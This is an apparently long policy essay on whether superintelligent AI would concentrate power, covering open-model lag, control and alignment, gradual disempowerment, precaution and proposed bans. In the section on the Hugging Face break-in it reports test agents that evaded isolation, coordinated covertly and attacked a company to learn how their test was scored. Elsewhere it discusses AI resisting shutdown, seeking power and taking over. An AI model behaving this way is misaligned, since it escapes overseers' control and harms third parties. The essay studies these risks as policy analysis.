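In spring 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public, because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. The company gave access to its own staff, a few customers, and the members of Project Glasswing, a defensive programme that includes Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, announcing on 1 September 2026 that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

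The restrictions let companies that maintain important software use the model first, so they can repair flaws before criminals discover them. But the restrictions also create the exclusive access that Forethought warns about in its report on coups. Anthropic, a private company, chose which institutions could use Mythos to protect themselves, and everyone else had to wait. A government that depends on a foreign company for such protection loses some of its independence. Neither release is evidence of an attempt to seize power, and both companies announced the restrictions publicly, so others could object or build their own defences.

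AI is taking over some of the research inside AI laboratories. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. The number warrants caution because Anthropic defined "led" itself and used its own models to make the ratings. If the trend is real, it affects who holds power, because a laboratory that needs fewer researchers has fewer people who might notice a hidden loyalty, refuse to help with it, or tell the public.

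### How quickly others catch up

The best evidence against concentration is that open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. Epoch AI compares the two using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. In October 2025, Epoch estimated the average lag at about three months. On 29 May 2026, it estimated that the most capable open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, since January.

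In the scores behind that estimate, for example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the top open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can prepare for public tests, which might explain the difference. The private results could also exaggerate the gap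 if the companies that host open models run them badly.

Epoch's estimates also leave out models that developers still use only internally, so the public is further behind the best AI than the estimates imply. The lag is probably between a few months and a year, and there is no sign that it is disappearing.

Even so, the models available to everyone can do a great deal. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue soar. Epoch then tested GLM-5.3 on a more alarming task, finding and exploiting security flaws in the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code that repairs a flaw before the repair reaches users, so an attacker can study the code to find the flaw. In an offline experiment, GLM-5.3 did this without human help for six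 recent versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, and built web pages that could steal files from a visitor's computer. The researchers could not repeat the result with Google's Chrome.

Prices for a given level of ability have also fallen quickly. In January 2025, Epoch described DeepSeek-R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at one thirtieth of the cost. That August, it found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year. People can therefore use AI about as capable as last year's best without a data centre or a large budget.

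The lead also changes hands often. In the scores Epoch published in May 2026, it changed four times in seven months, from OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December, Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in March. Most of the new leaders were nearly tied with the models they overtook. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by only 0.3 points, while the uncertainty range for each score was more than ten points wide. These changes suggest that OpenAI and Google were roughly level.

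Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The gain was larger than the trend among earlier reasoning models predicted. Bogaart and colleagues acknowledge that AI's contributions to AI research could accelerate progress, but call the score "just one data point". The record also passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, whereas a laboratory whose automated research was already producing a runaway lead should hold the record for longer and longer.

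### Why both trends can continue

Older AI capabilities can spread while a few organisations still control the newest ones, because model weights are easier to copy than chips. Microsoft, for example, can decide who uses the chips in its data centres.

Suppose a small company runs an open-weight model on eight H100s. OpenAI could download the same model, and at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, about 218,000 times as much computing capacity. It could run vastly more copies or give each copy far longer to work on a problem. A single copy may be enough for a student or a burglar, but replacing a civil service would take a great many copies, and having the weights would solve only a small part of that problem.

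How much the lag matters also depends on the speed of progress. By the lead-time formula above, a four-month lead is modest if AI labour doubles once a year but enormous if it doubles every month. If progress speeds up, open-weight models could therefore fall further behind in capability even if the lag stays at four months.

The spread of open-weight models also depends on decisions by a few companies. The leading open models on Epoch's index in early 2026 came from Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. These companies could stop publishing their best weights, or their government could forbid it. People would still have the models they had already downloaded, but those would fall another month behind every month until another developer released better ones.

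### How fast capability becomes power

Even a large lead in capability might give its owner little power if the rest of the world is slow to use AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products, deciding to adopt them, and spreading them through society. Organisations have to change their habits, structures and sometimes their legal duties before a new technology has much effect. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades.

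Electricity is one of their examples. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors made little difference to productivity statistics. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and gave workers more autonomy.

Mistakes slow adoption further where lives are at stake, because they make hospitals and regulators cautious. The health software company Epic built an AI tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to detect sepsis that doctors had already noticed.

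If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, other people would have time to respond to a developer with a far better model. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the obstacles that would slow the developer lie in organisations, laws and the physical world, and improving the AI's design cannot remove them.

Business data from November 2026 give this prediction mixed support. Ramp, a payments company, tracks which AI services 85,000 of its customers buy. About 45% pay for Anthropic's, but that share has barely grown since July, and OpenAI's share has been flat since mid-2025. However, Understanding AI, citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports that customers who bought from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much a year later.

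Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring how intensively people use AI. They point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. By that standard, a tenfold rise in spending is strong evidence of rapid change, at least among existing customers. But we can't tell from it whether those businesses have reorganised so thoroughly that they could no longer manage without AI.

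The main reply to the diffusion argument is that a developer can use its own AI to design experiments without waiting for other organizations to adopt it or regulators to approve it. Epoch estimated from reported figures that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and development. A developer could therefore gain a large lead in capability while most of the economy still worked as before.

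In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that someone who wants to cause harm does not have to go through slow organisational adoption. They rely instead on improving society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, for example by helping schools, hospitals and power grid operators find weaknesses in their systems. They add that open-weight models and paid access to closed ones keep the public at most a few months behind the frontier.

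The reply works well for research and hacking, which a developer could do largely with its own computers. It is weaker for routes to power that depend on factories or government contracts, because opponents can see those. Replacing soldiers with robots would be the kind of high-risk use of AI where Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow progress. But a government can speed up adoption in ways that aren't possible across a whole economy, since a president can order an army to adopt a system.

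### Power outside the frontier laboratories

Focusing on a few laboratories may be misleading. A 2026 analysis from the American research institute RAND argues that much of AI's power already lies in millions of models, applications and agents that governments cannot keep track of. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs.) The author attributes this power less to great intelligence than to speed, low running costs, excellent memory and ease of copying, which are ordinary advantages of machines. A company can use thousands of copies of a mediocre model for work that no single person could do.

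The author describes the result as a distributed superintelligence that already exists, because many systems together can do things that none can do alone. Nobody commands these millions of unrelated agents, whereas the hypothetical superintelligence at issue here might follow one person's orders. If the description is accurate, it is evidence that power is spreading and that rules covering only a few laboratories would miss many dangers.

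Widely available AI does not necessarily restrain a powerful person. Printing presses are common in some dictatorships, but the police may still control what people print. A thousand small businesses with their own AI agents could resist a ruler only if they could act together and were secure enough to keep their systems running.

### Market share and political power

The measurements most relevant to political power are those of what someone could do despite resistance. Restricted cyber capabilities could help their holder attack opponents. Automated research could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs. The location of chips determines which government can seize them or turn them off. The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how long a developer can keep a capability to itself, but it is little evidence of who could use that capability on a large scale.

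Chip ownership, capital spending, revenue and customer numbers mainly measure economic power. A company can own a quarter of the world's AI compute and still pay taxes, obey export controls and lose lawsuits. Governments have ordinary tools for dealing with this kind of concentration, such as antitrust law. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommends that American policymakers issue antitrust guidance defining acceptable levels of concentration at each stage of the AI industry.

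Companies can use economic power to gain political influence, but the AI industry did not control American politics in late 2026. The five hyperscalers' capital spending equalled 2.3% of US economic output in the first nine months of the year, more than the country spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. But in November, after many candidates had campaigned against data centres, voters gave the Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. Understanding AI reports that many people expect the new majorities to put AI regulation near the top of their agenda in January 2027.

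## Would people hold the power, or would the AI?

The argument for precaution is that superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever controls it, which assumes that somebody would control it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argues that nobody could do so for long. If he is right, a company or government that builds a superintelligence to gain power would lose the power it already has.

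### The Control Inversion thesis

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre argues that AI gives people power as long as it works like a tool. As it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, he expects it to absorb power instead. In his view, a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, because winning would only decide who released an uncontrollable power.

Aguirre counts AI as under meaningful human control only if people can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons to expect people to lose these abilities.

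One argument that the AI would hold the power is that control sets people against a system that is faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. This assumes that the system would resist, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why it might. If an AI's goals conflict with what people want, people will probably try to switch it off or correct it, which gives it an incentive to disempower them. It would also have reason to seek money and technology, because they help achieve almost any goal. Bales takes this reasoning seriously but guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

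Aguirre's argument from speed applies even to an AI that tries to obey. He imagines the human chief executive of a company that runs fifty times faster than she does. While she sleeps for eight hours, each of her employees gets 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, explains in *Import AI 435* (2025) that well-meaning employees would find ways around her because they couldn't keep waiting for her approval. She would keep her title but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. The problem gets worse as the number of AI systems grows. Fifty systems that each work at fifty times human speed do 2,500 hours of work in an hour, more than a full-time employee does in a year.

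The remaining reason is competition. An owner could order her AI to wait for approval before every important decision, but she would fall behind rivals who let theirs act without it.

Aguirre doesn't rule out controlled superintelligence altogether. Developers might achieve it by expanding a system's abilities gradually and proving mathematically that it has certain properties, for example that a person can shut it down. According to *Keep the Future Human*, such proofs are possible today for quite short programs. He thinks this approach would require the industry to reverse nearly all its current priorities.

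### Control, alignment and power

In the podcast interview *AI: Autonomous or controllable?* (Clearer Thinking, 2025), Aguirre distinguishes control from alignment. Parents who try hard to keep their children safe are aligned with them, but the children do not control the parents. A chief executive can control employees who disagree with her about politics, because they still do what she tells them. He thinks people could no more control a superintelligence than a fern could control General Motors, so they would probably survive only if it were aligned with them.

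A person can have great power without following every decision made on their behalf. A dictator cannot read all his ministries' paperwork, and he mainly cares whether they deliver what he asked for. An AI that reliably pursued one man's aims would make him very powerful even if he understood none of its methods. A better test of whether he is in charge is whether the AI follows his new wishes when he changes his mind. If it sticks to his old ones, or does what it judges to be good for him, he is no longer in charge, much like a child whose parents decide for him.

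The writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that people who nominally have control but can't exercise it have lost it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the proposal he was reviewing, would require AI systems, like professional advisers, to be loyal, be open about their actions and obtain informed consent for important decisions. Their operators would also get help with forecasting, because people cannot give informed consent to consequences they do not foresee. Aguirre's argument from speed is a problem for this plan. An adviser that works fifty times faster than its client must either ask for consent constantly or decide alone which decisions are important.

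### If the AI obeys

Other researchers are more hopeful about control. Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, describes a path to safety in which developers control powerful AI systems' motives and options well enough to use their labour. The leading AI companies have broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence. A researcher who recently founded the nonprofit Resolution told Tom Reed (2026) of 80,000 Hours that these plans could work, but nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a crucial change as models surpass human intelligence, so success with today's models may not carry over.

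If developers do succeed in making AI follow orders, the main danger is the person giving them. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies, whether or not AI goes rogue. He thinks many people find rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that superintelligence doesn't threaten humanity's survival. He also warns that much alignment research, though well intended, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

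Aligning AI with everybody would avoid giving one person all the power, but people want different things. Aguirre points to proofs that no method of combining many people's preferences can meet certain requirements that those people would all endorse. In practice, someone would have to choose whose preferences count.

Developers could also train AI to refuse orders that would help someone seize power, as Anthropic says it wants Claude to do. This protects everyone else by taking some control away from the owner, but if the AI's judgment were bad, the same training might lead it to resist a legitimate correction. A regulator who requires AI to always obey its operator therefore makes a coup easier, while one who requires AI to refuse bad orders has to trust the AI to recognize them.

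### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and then moved to contain them.

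METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

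Several of Aguirre's five conditions for control were not met here. OpenAI's limits on the agents did not hold, and its staff could not override an attack they did not know about. But OpenAI could still act against the agents once it knew about the attack, and investigators could later reconstruct much of what the agents had done.

The break-in is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The agents were good at hacking but far from superintelligent. They were also taking a hacking test and, by METR's account, were seeking information about that test, not lasting power. Better barriers might have stopped them, so the incident was partly an organisation's ordinary failure to secure a dangerous experiment. We can't infer from it whether such barriers would contain a far more capable system.

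The people who run AI systems do not always decide what those systems do. Someone who used thousands of AI agents to stage a coup would also have to keep them from doing things he had not asked for, and he would have fewer people to help him watch them.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose most of their power to AI that never disobeys. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how this might happen through many small decisions, without anyone seizing power. Institutions that replace people with AI have less reason to respond to what people want, much like Carvalho's owners who no longer need workers. Each institution has an incentive to keep replacing people because it may fall behind if it refuses.

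Competition between companies could make this process self-reinforcing. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which companies automate to work faster and then prefer to trade with other automated companies, because those can close deals sooner. A company whose managers still read every contract would lose business. Eventually, automated industries might supply everything that other automated industries need. This economy could keep running without any people, and Critch and Russell think it could lead to human extinction.

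Carvalho expects the owners of AI to keep their power, but they too may lose it through gradual disempowerment. A chief executive who often overruled her company's AI would fall behind competitors who did not, and her shareholders might replace her.

Bales distinguishes two kinds of loss. What he calls incapacitation is when people can no longer get food and shelter, form social connections or build meaningful lives. Disenfranchisement is when humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. People could be disenfranchised and still live comfortably, so rising incomes would not show that they remained in charge. He adds that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

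Handing decisions to AI does not by itself make people's loss of power permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people may keep the legal right to decide, the means to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A city that lets AI run its buses can still dismiss the supplier. Replacing an AI that ran the power grid would be harder if no engineer remembered how to run the grid by hand.

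*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is questionable if AI also damages the economic and political systems it depends on. Chip factories need stable electricity, enforceable contracts and international trade. If those broke down, AI progress might stall before people lost their influence for good, though the breakdown would itself be a disaster.

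### Four cases

Whether anyone can control superintelligence is a separate question from how many developers have it. People may or may not be able to control it, and one developer or several may have it. That makes four cases, each of which calls for different rules.

| | One developer | Many developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Controllable AI** | Danger: the controller seizes power. Rules should limit what the controller can order. | Danger: misuse and conflict. Rules should limit access to dangerous abilities and hold users responsible. |
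| **Uncontrollable AI** | Danger: the AI takes power. Rules should require proof of control before anyone builds it. | Danger: the least careful developer loses control. Rules should bind every developer. |

If one developer had controllable AI, ordinary safety tests would not help much, because a perfectly obedient system could pass them all. The rules would have to restrain the people in charge. For example, a law could require several officials to approve the most consequential orders, and independent auditors could check the AI for hidden loyalties.

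If many developers had controllable AI, none could easily dominate the rest, but more people could do serious harm. To use invented numbers, suppose one person in a million would start a pandemic if they could. If 100 million people had AI good enough to help them, about 100 would try. Regulators could keep the most dangerous abilities away from the public and make developers pay for damage. States would also need agreements to stop their rivalry from turning into war. None of this would prevent gradual disempowerment, which can happen without misuse. To address that, lawmakers might have to reserve certain decisions for people, even where AI would make them faster.

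Rules about who may give orders are of little use if the AI doesn't follow orders. Regulators have to act before a developer builds an AI that can't be controlled. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes that a national authority approve developers' safety plans before they train highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems, and that developers deploy these systems only with a shutdown mechanism that nobody can remove. Aguirre also demands guarantees that the systems can be controlled. As in other safety-critical industries, developers would have to estimate the probability of failure and justify the estimate. If only one developer were close to building such a system, regulators would at least have only one project to stop.

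If many developers build superintelligence, a single failure could be enough for an AI to take power. Suppose ten projects each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a superintelligence. The probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Projects that use similar methods would tend to fail together, which would lower that probability, but a race might raise it by making each project less careful.

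In the example, a government that merged the ten projects into one could cut the chance of losing control from 40% to 5%. But if people kept control of the AI, all the power would be in one place, where a coup would be easiest. Regulators would have to decide whether to merge the projects before they knew whether the AI was controllable, and a system might stop being controllable as it improved.

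### Would a coup make an AI takeover easier?

Davidson has argued that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI takeover. He made a more cautious case when Forethought published its report on coups, writing that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, the risk would deserve work because so few people were working on it.

In the online discussion that followed, a commenter objected that a coup might then be the best thing that could happen to humanity. Suppose rule by one person would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. If a coup ended the race that makes an AI takeover likely, anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover above 10% should prefer the coup.

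That conclusion depends on how likely an AI takeover remains after a coup. Suppose the chance without a coup is 30%, which makes the expected loss 30%. If the chance after a coup is *q*, the expected loss is 10% × (1 − *q*) + 100% × *q*, which exceeds 30% once *q* is above about 22%. A coup that left the chance of an AI takeover unchanged would therefore increase the expected loss.

Another participant argued that an attempted coup could make an AI takeover much easier. The plotter has to trust AI to seize power for him, and he cannot easily have people check it, because most people would oppose the coup. An AI with aims of its own could keep the power. If it instead handed the power to him, developers had probably been doing well at making AI obey, so an AI takeover would have been unlikely anyway. On this view, coups that leave a person in power mostly happen where otherwise nobody would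 have taken over.

Even a leader who received the power might not keep it. A misaligned AI could leave him in office for a while because a human head of state is useful in international politics. He would believe he was in charge, and so might everyone else. A coup in one country would also not end its race with other countries unless that country was far ahead.

Participants in the discussion agreed that measures to prevent coups differ in how they affect the risk of AI takeover. Audits for hidden loyalties may also find aims that nobody intended, and good security makes it harder for anyone to tamper with training. Davidson suggested that fear of a coup might persuade people to slow AI development even if they see too little evidence of misalignment to justify slowing it. A commenter worried that leaders would instead put their own allies in charge of the AI labs and race even faster against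 China.

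## Does the risk of concentrated power justify precautionary rules?

Environmental lawyers have long argued about when governments should restrict something that nobody has yet proved harmful, and many of them rely on the precautionary principle. Few people reject its weak form, but its strong form would support much stricter limits on AI.

### Two forms of the precautionary principle

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, a government that faces a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not put off cost-effective measures merely because the science is uncertain. Applied to superintelligence, this means that governments could not justify doing nothing merely because nobody has proved that power would concentrate. The declaration leaves open how strict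 the rules should be, and because it covers only cost-effective measures, governments can still compare costs and benefits as usual.

In 1998, scientists, lawyers and campaigners meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle. They called for precautions even before cause and effect were fully established, and said that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. The strictest versions of the principle forbid an activity until its proponent has shown that it is safe.

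When the evidence is inconclusive, development goes ahead if regulators have to prove danger and stops if developers have to prove safety. Nobody can test a superintelligence that does not exist, so the evidence on both sides will be thin, and who bears the burden of proof may decide the outcome. The standard of proof matters too. Drug regulators accept good trials as evidence of safety, but a rule that required certainty would be a permanent ban.

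It is also hard to say what a developer would have to prove about the risk of concentrated power. A drug is equally safe whoever owns the factory, but an obedient AI system becomes more or less dangerous when its owner changes. A developer could show that no executive can instruct the system in secret and that outside auditors found no hidden loyalties. Regulators still wouldn't know what the next chief executive, or a government that seized the company, would do with the system. A licence that addressed concentrated power would therefore need conditions that continue after approval.

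### Why irreversible harm favours waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a reason for caution that does not depend on fear of risk. If a government floods a valley to build a dam, it cannot get the valley back, but if it waits, it can still build the dam later. Keeping that choice open has value whenever people expect to learn something useful before they have to make it.

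To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that a new AI system would let its owner seize power permanently, which counts as a loss of 100. Waiting a year causes a loss of 2, but by then researchers will know whether the danger is real, and nobody will build the system if it is. The expected loss is therefore 10 from building now and only 2 from waiting.

If courts could undo the seizure within months, the damage might be only 5. Building now would then have an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the loss from waiting. Waiting is also a mistake if nobody learns anything during the year and the developer builds the system anyway, since the expected loss is then 12. The case for a pause therefore depends on what people would do with the time. They might, for example, develop better audits for hidden loyalties or pass a law on whose orders military robots must refuse.

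### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the standard objection to the strong precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Regulation creates risks too, so a rule against taking unproven risks forbids both regulating and not regulating. An agency that demands more evidence about new drugs protects some patients from harmful drugs, but others die waiting for effective ones. Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. He does not object to the weak version.

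Delaying superintelligence could do the same kind of harm. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligent medical research would eventually prevent one in a hundred of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 600,000 more deaths. A delay could also help cause the disaster it was meant to prevent, by allowing a less scrupulous developer to build superintelligence first.

One argument for precautionary rules is that waiting too long is easier to correct than letting power concentrate. A society that delays the technology can still build it later, but a society that has lost its courts and elections may have no way to restore them. This is a good reason to give permanent losses extra weight, but it does not settle the question, because people who die during the delay are also a permanent loss.

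The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers another reply in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He restricts the principle to cases where people cannot estimate the probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face an unacceptable outcome if they take the risk. He thinks it is reasonable in those cases to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein himself later defended special precautions against catastrophic and irreversible harms.

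Gardiner's rule would favour a pause if pausing guaranteed a tolerable future. But if a rival could use the pause to take over the world, pausing and continuing have roughly the same worst case, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. Someone then has to estimate, at least crudely, which option makes the catastrophe more likely.

### When delay is worth its cost

A simple inequality sets out that comparison. Delay is worth its cost when

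(*a* − *b*) × *L* > *c*

Here *a* is how much delay lowers the chance that builders who obey the rules cause an irreversible loss, and *b* is how much it raises the chance that unregulated builders overtake them and cause one. *L* is the size of the loss, and *c* is all other harm from delay, such as later medical treatments.

Suppose *L* is 100 and *c* is 0.5. If delay cuts the risk from regulated builders by two percentage points and raises the risk from unregulated builders by one, the gain is (0.02 − 0.01) × 100 = 1. That exceeds 0.5, so delay is worthwhile. If the risk from unregulated builders rises by two points instead, the gain is zero and delay is a mistake. These numbers, like those in the table, are illustrative.

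| Situation | *a* | *b* | *L* | Gain from delay | Worth a cost of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals gain a little | 2 points | 1 point | 100 | 1 | Yes |
| Rivals gain a lot | 2 points | 2 points | 100 | 0 | No |
| Rivals slow down too | 2 points | −1 point | 100 | 3 | Yes |
| The loss is partly reversible | 2 points | 1 point | 20 | 0.2 | No |

People who favour precaution often stress how terrible permanent rule by a few would be. The worse it would be, the larger *L* is, and a large enough *L* makes the ordinary drawbacks of delay unimportant. But *L* doesn't affect whether *a* − *b* is positive or negative. If a pause would help a dangerous rival more than it restrained everyone else, a larger *L* would strengthen the case against the pause.

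The formula also treats every irreversible loss as equally bad, which many people would dispute. An American might think permanent rule by the Chinese Communist Party would be twice as bad as permanent rule by an American company. If those losses are set at 200 and 100, the first row of the table becomes 0.02 × 100 − 0.01 × 200 = 0, and delay is no longer worthwhile. Somebody in Beijing could instead count rule by the American company as twice as bad and conclude that the same delay is worthwhile.

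### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The strictest proposal before the US Congress, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is an outright ban on superintelligence. They announced it on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek such a ban. In March he had introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) that would have stopped construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

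Sanders introduced the new bill as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy unreleased ones, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is the strong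 form of precaution, because developers could not go ahead without satisfying the department.

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is low by 2026 standards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, but it imposes duties on their providers without pausing development.

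The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or any system able to destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). The second test depends on what a system could do, regardless of who controls it, so a perfectly obedient AI that could stage a coup for its owner would be illegal. The wording less obviously protects against a federal government that used AI to dominate its own citizens.

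An earlier definition, in Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader. It included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. OpenAI was claiming at the time that Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, so its critics could have argued that the company had already built a forbidden system. The bill as introduced covers only AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains.

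Other parts of the bill could still affect existing models. Casar told reporters that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Depending on how strictly the department interprets these words, the ban could cover some current AI systems or almost nothing.

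Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. These penalties would deter most executives but not one who expected to become too powerful to prosecute, so the department would have to intervene before the system was finished. The bill provides for this by having the department monitor advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

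The pause would stop today's leading companies from pulling further ahead, but they would keep the power and advantages they already have. OpenAI and Anthropic could go on selling the models they had released, while a newcomer could not train a competitor above the threshold. A small firm that fine-tunes a large open-weight model would also have to stop if the original training run exceeded 10^25 operations. Whether the later licensing system would favour large firms is a separate dispute.

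### Statements and voluntary promises

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

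Scientific consensus that a superintelligent system can be controlled would not address the danger of a coup, because plotters need a system they can control. Requiring public support could address it, since few people would knowingly approve a system that would let one company rule them. However, the statement doesn't specify how to measure public support, which country's public counts, or who would enforce the prohibition. Later bills and treaties would have to turn its goal into rules.

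In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested slowing AI development rather than stopping it. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators inside a company might notice an executive diverting compute or tampering with a model's loyalties. They would be a stronger check if the company could not dismiss them.

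On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). These measures could make it harder for an executive to secretly misuse a company's AI. But the accord is voluntary, so a company can abandon it, and auditing companies does little to restrain a president who wants obedient AI for himself.

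Developers' earlier promises are a reason for doubt. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all once said they would halt or pause development if it outpaced their safeguards, but that none of them took meaningful steps to back this up. That is too harsh on OpenAI, which had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August. But Anthropic weakened its promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). That exception would apply in a close race, when developers are under the most pressure to cut corners.

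### Draft treaties and their thresholds

A law in one country does not slow developers elsewhere, and may help them. A treaty that also slowed foreign projects could make *b* negative in the delay formula. Sanders and Casar's bill would make it American policy to seek such agreements, and several groups have already drafted terms.

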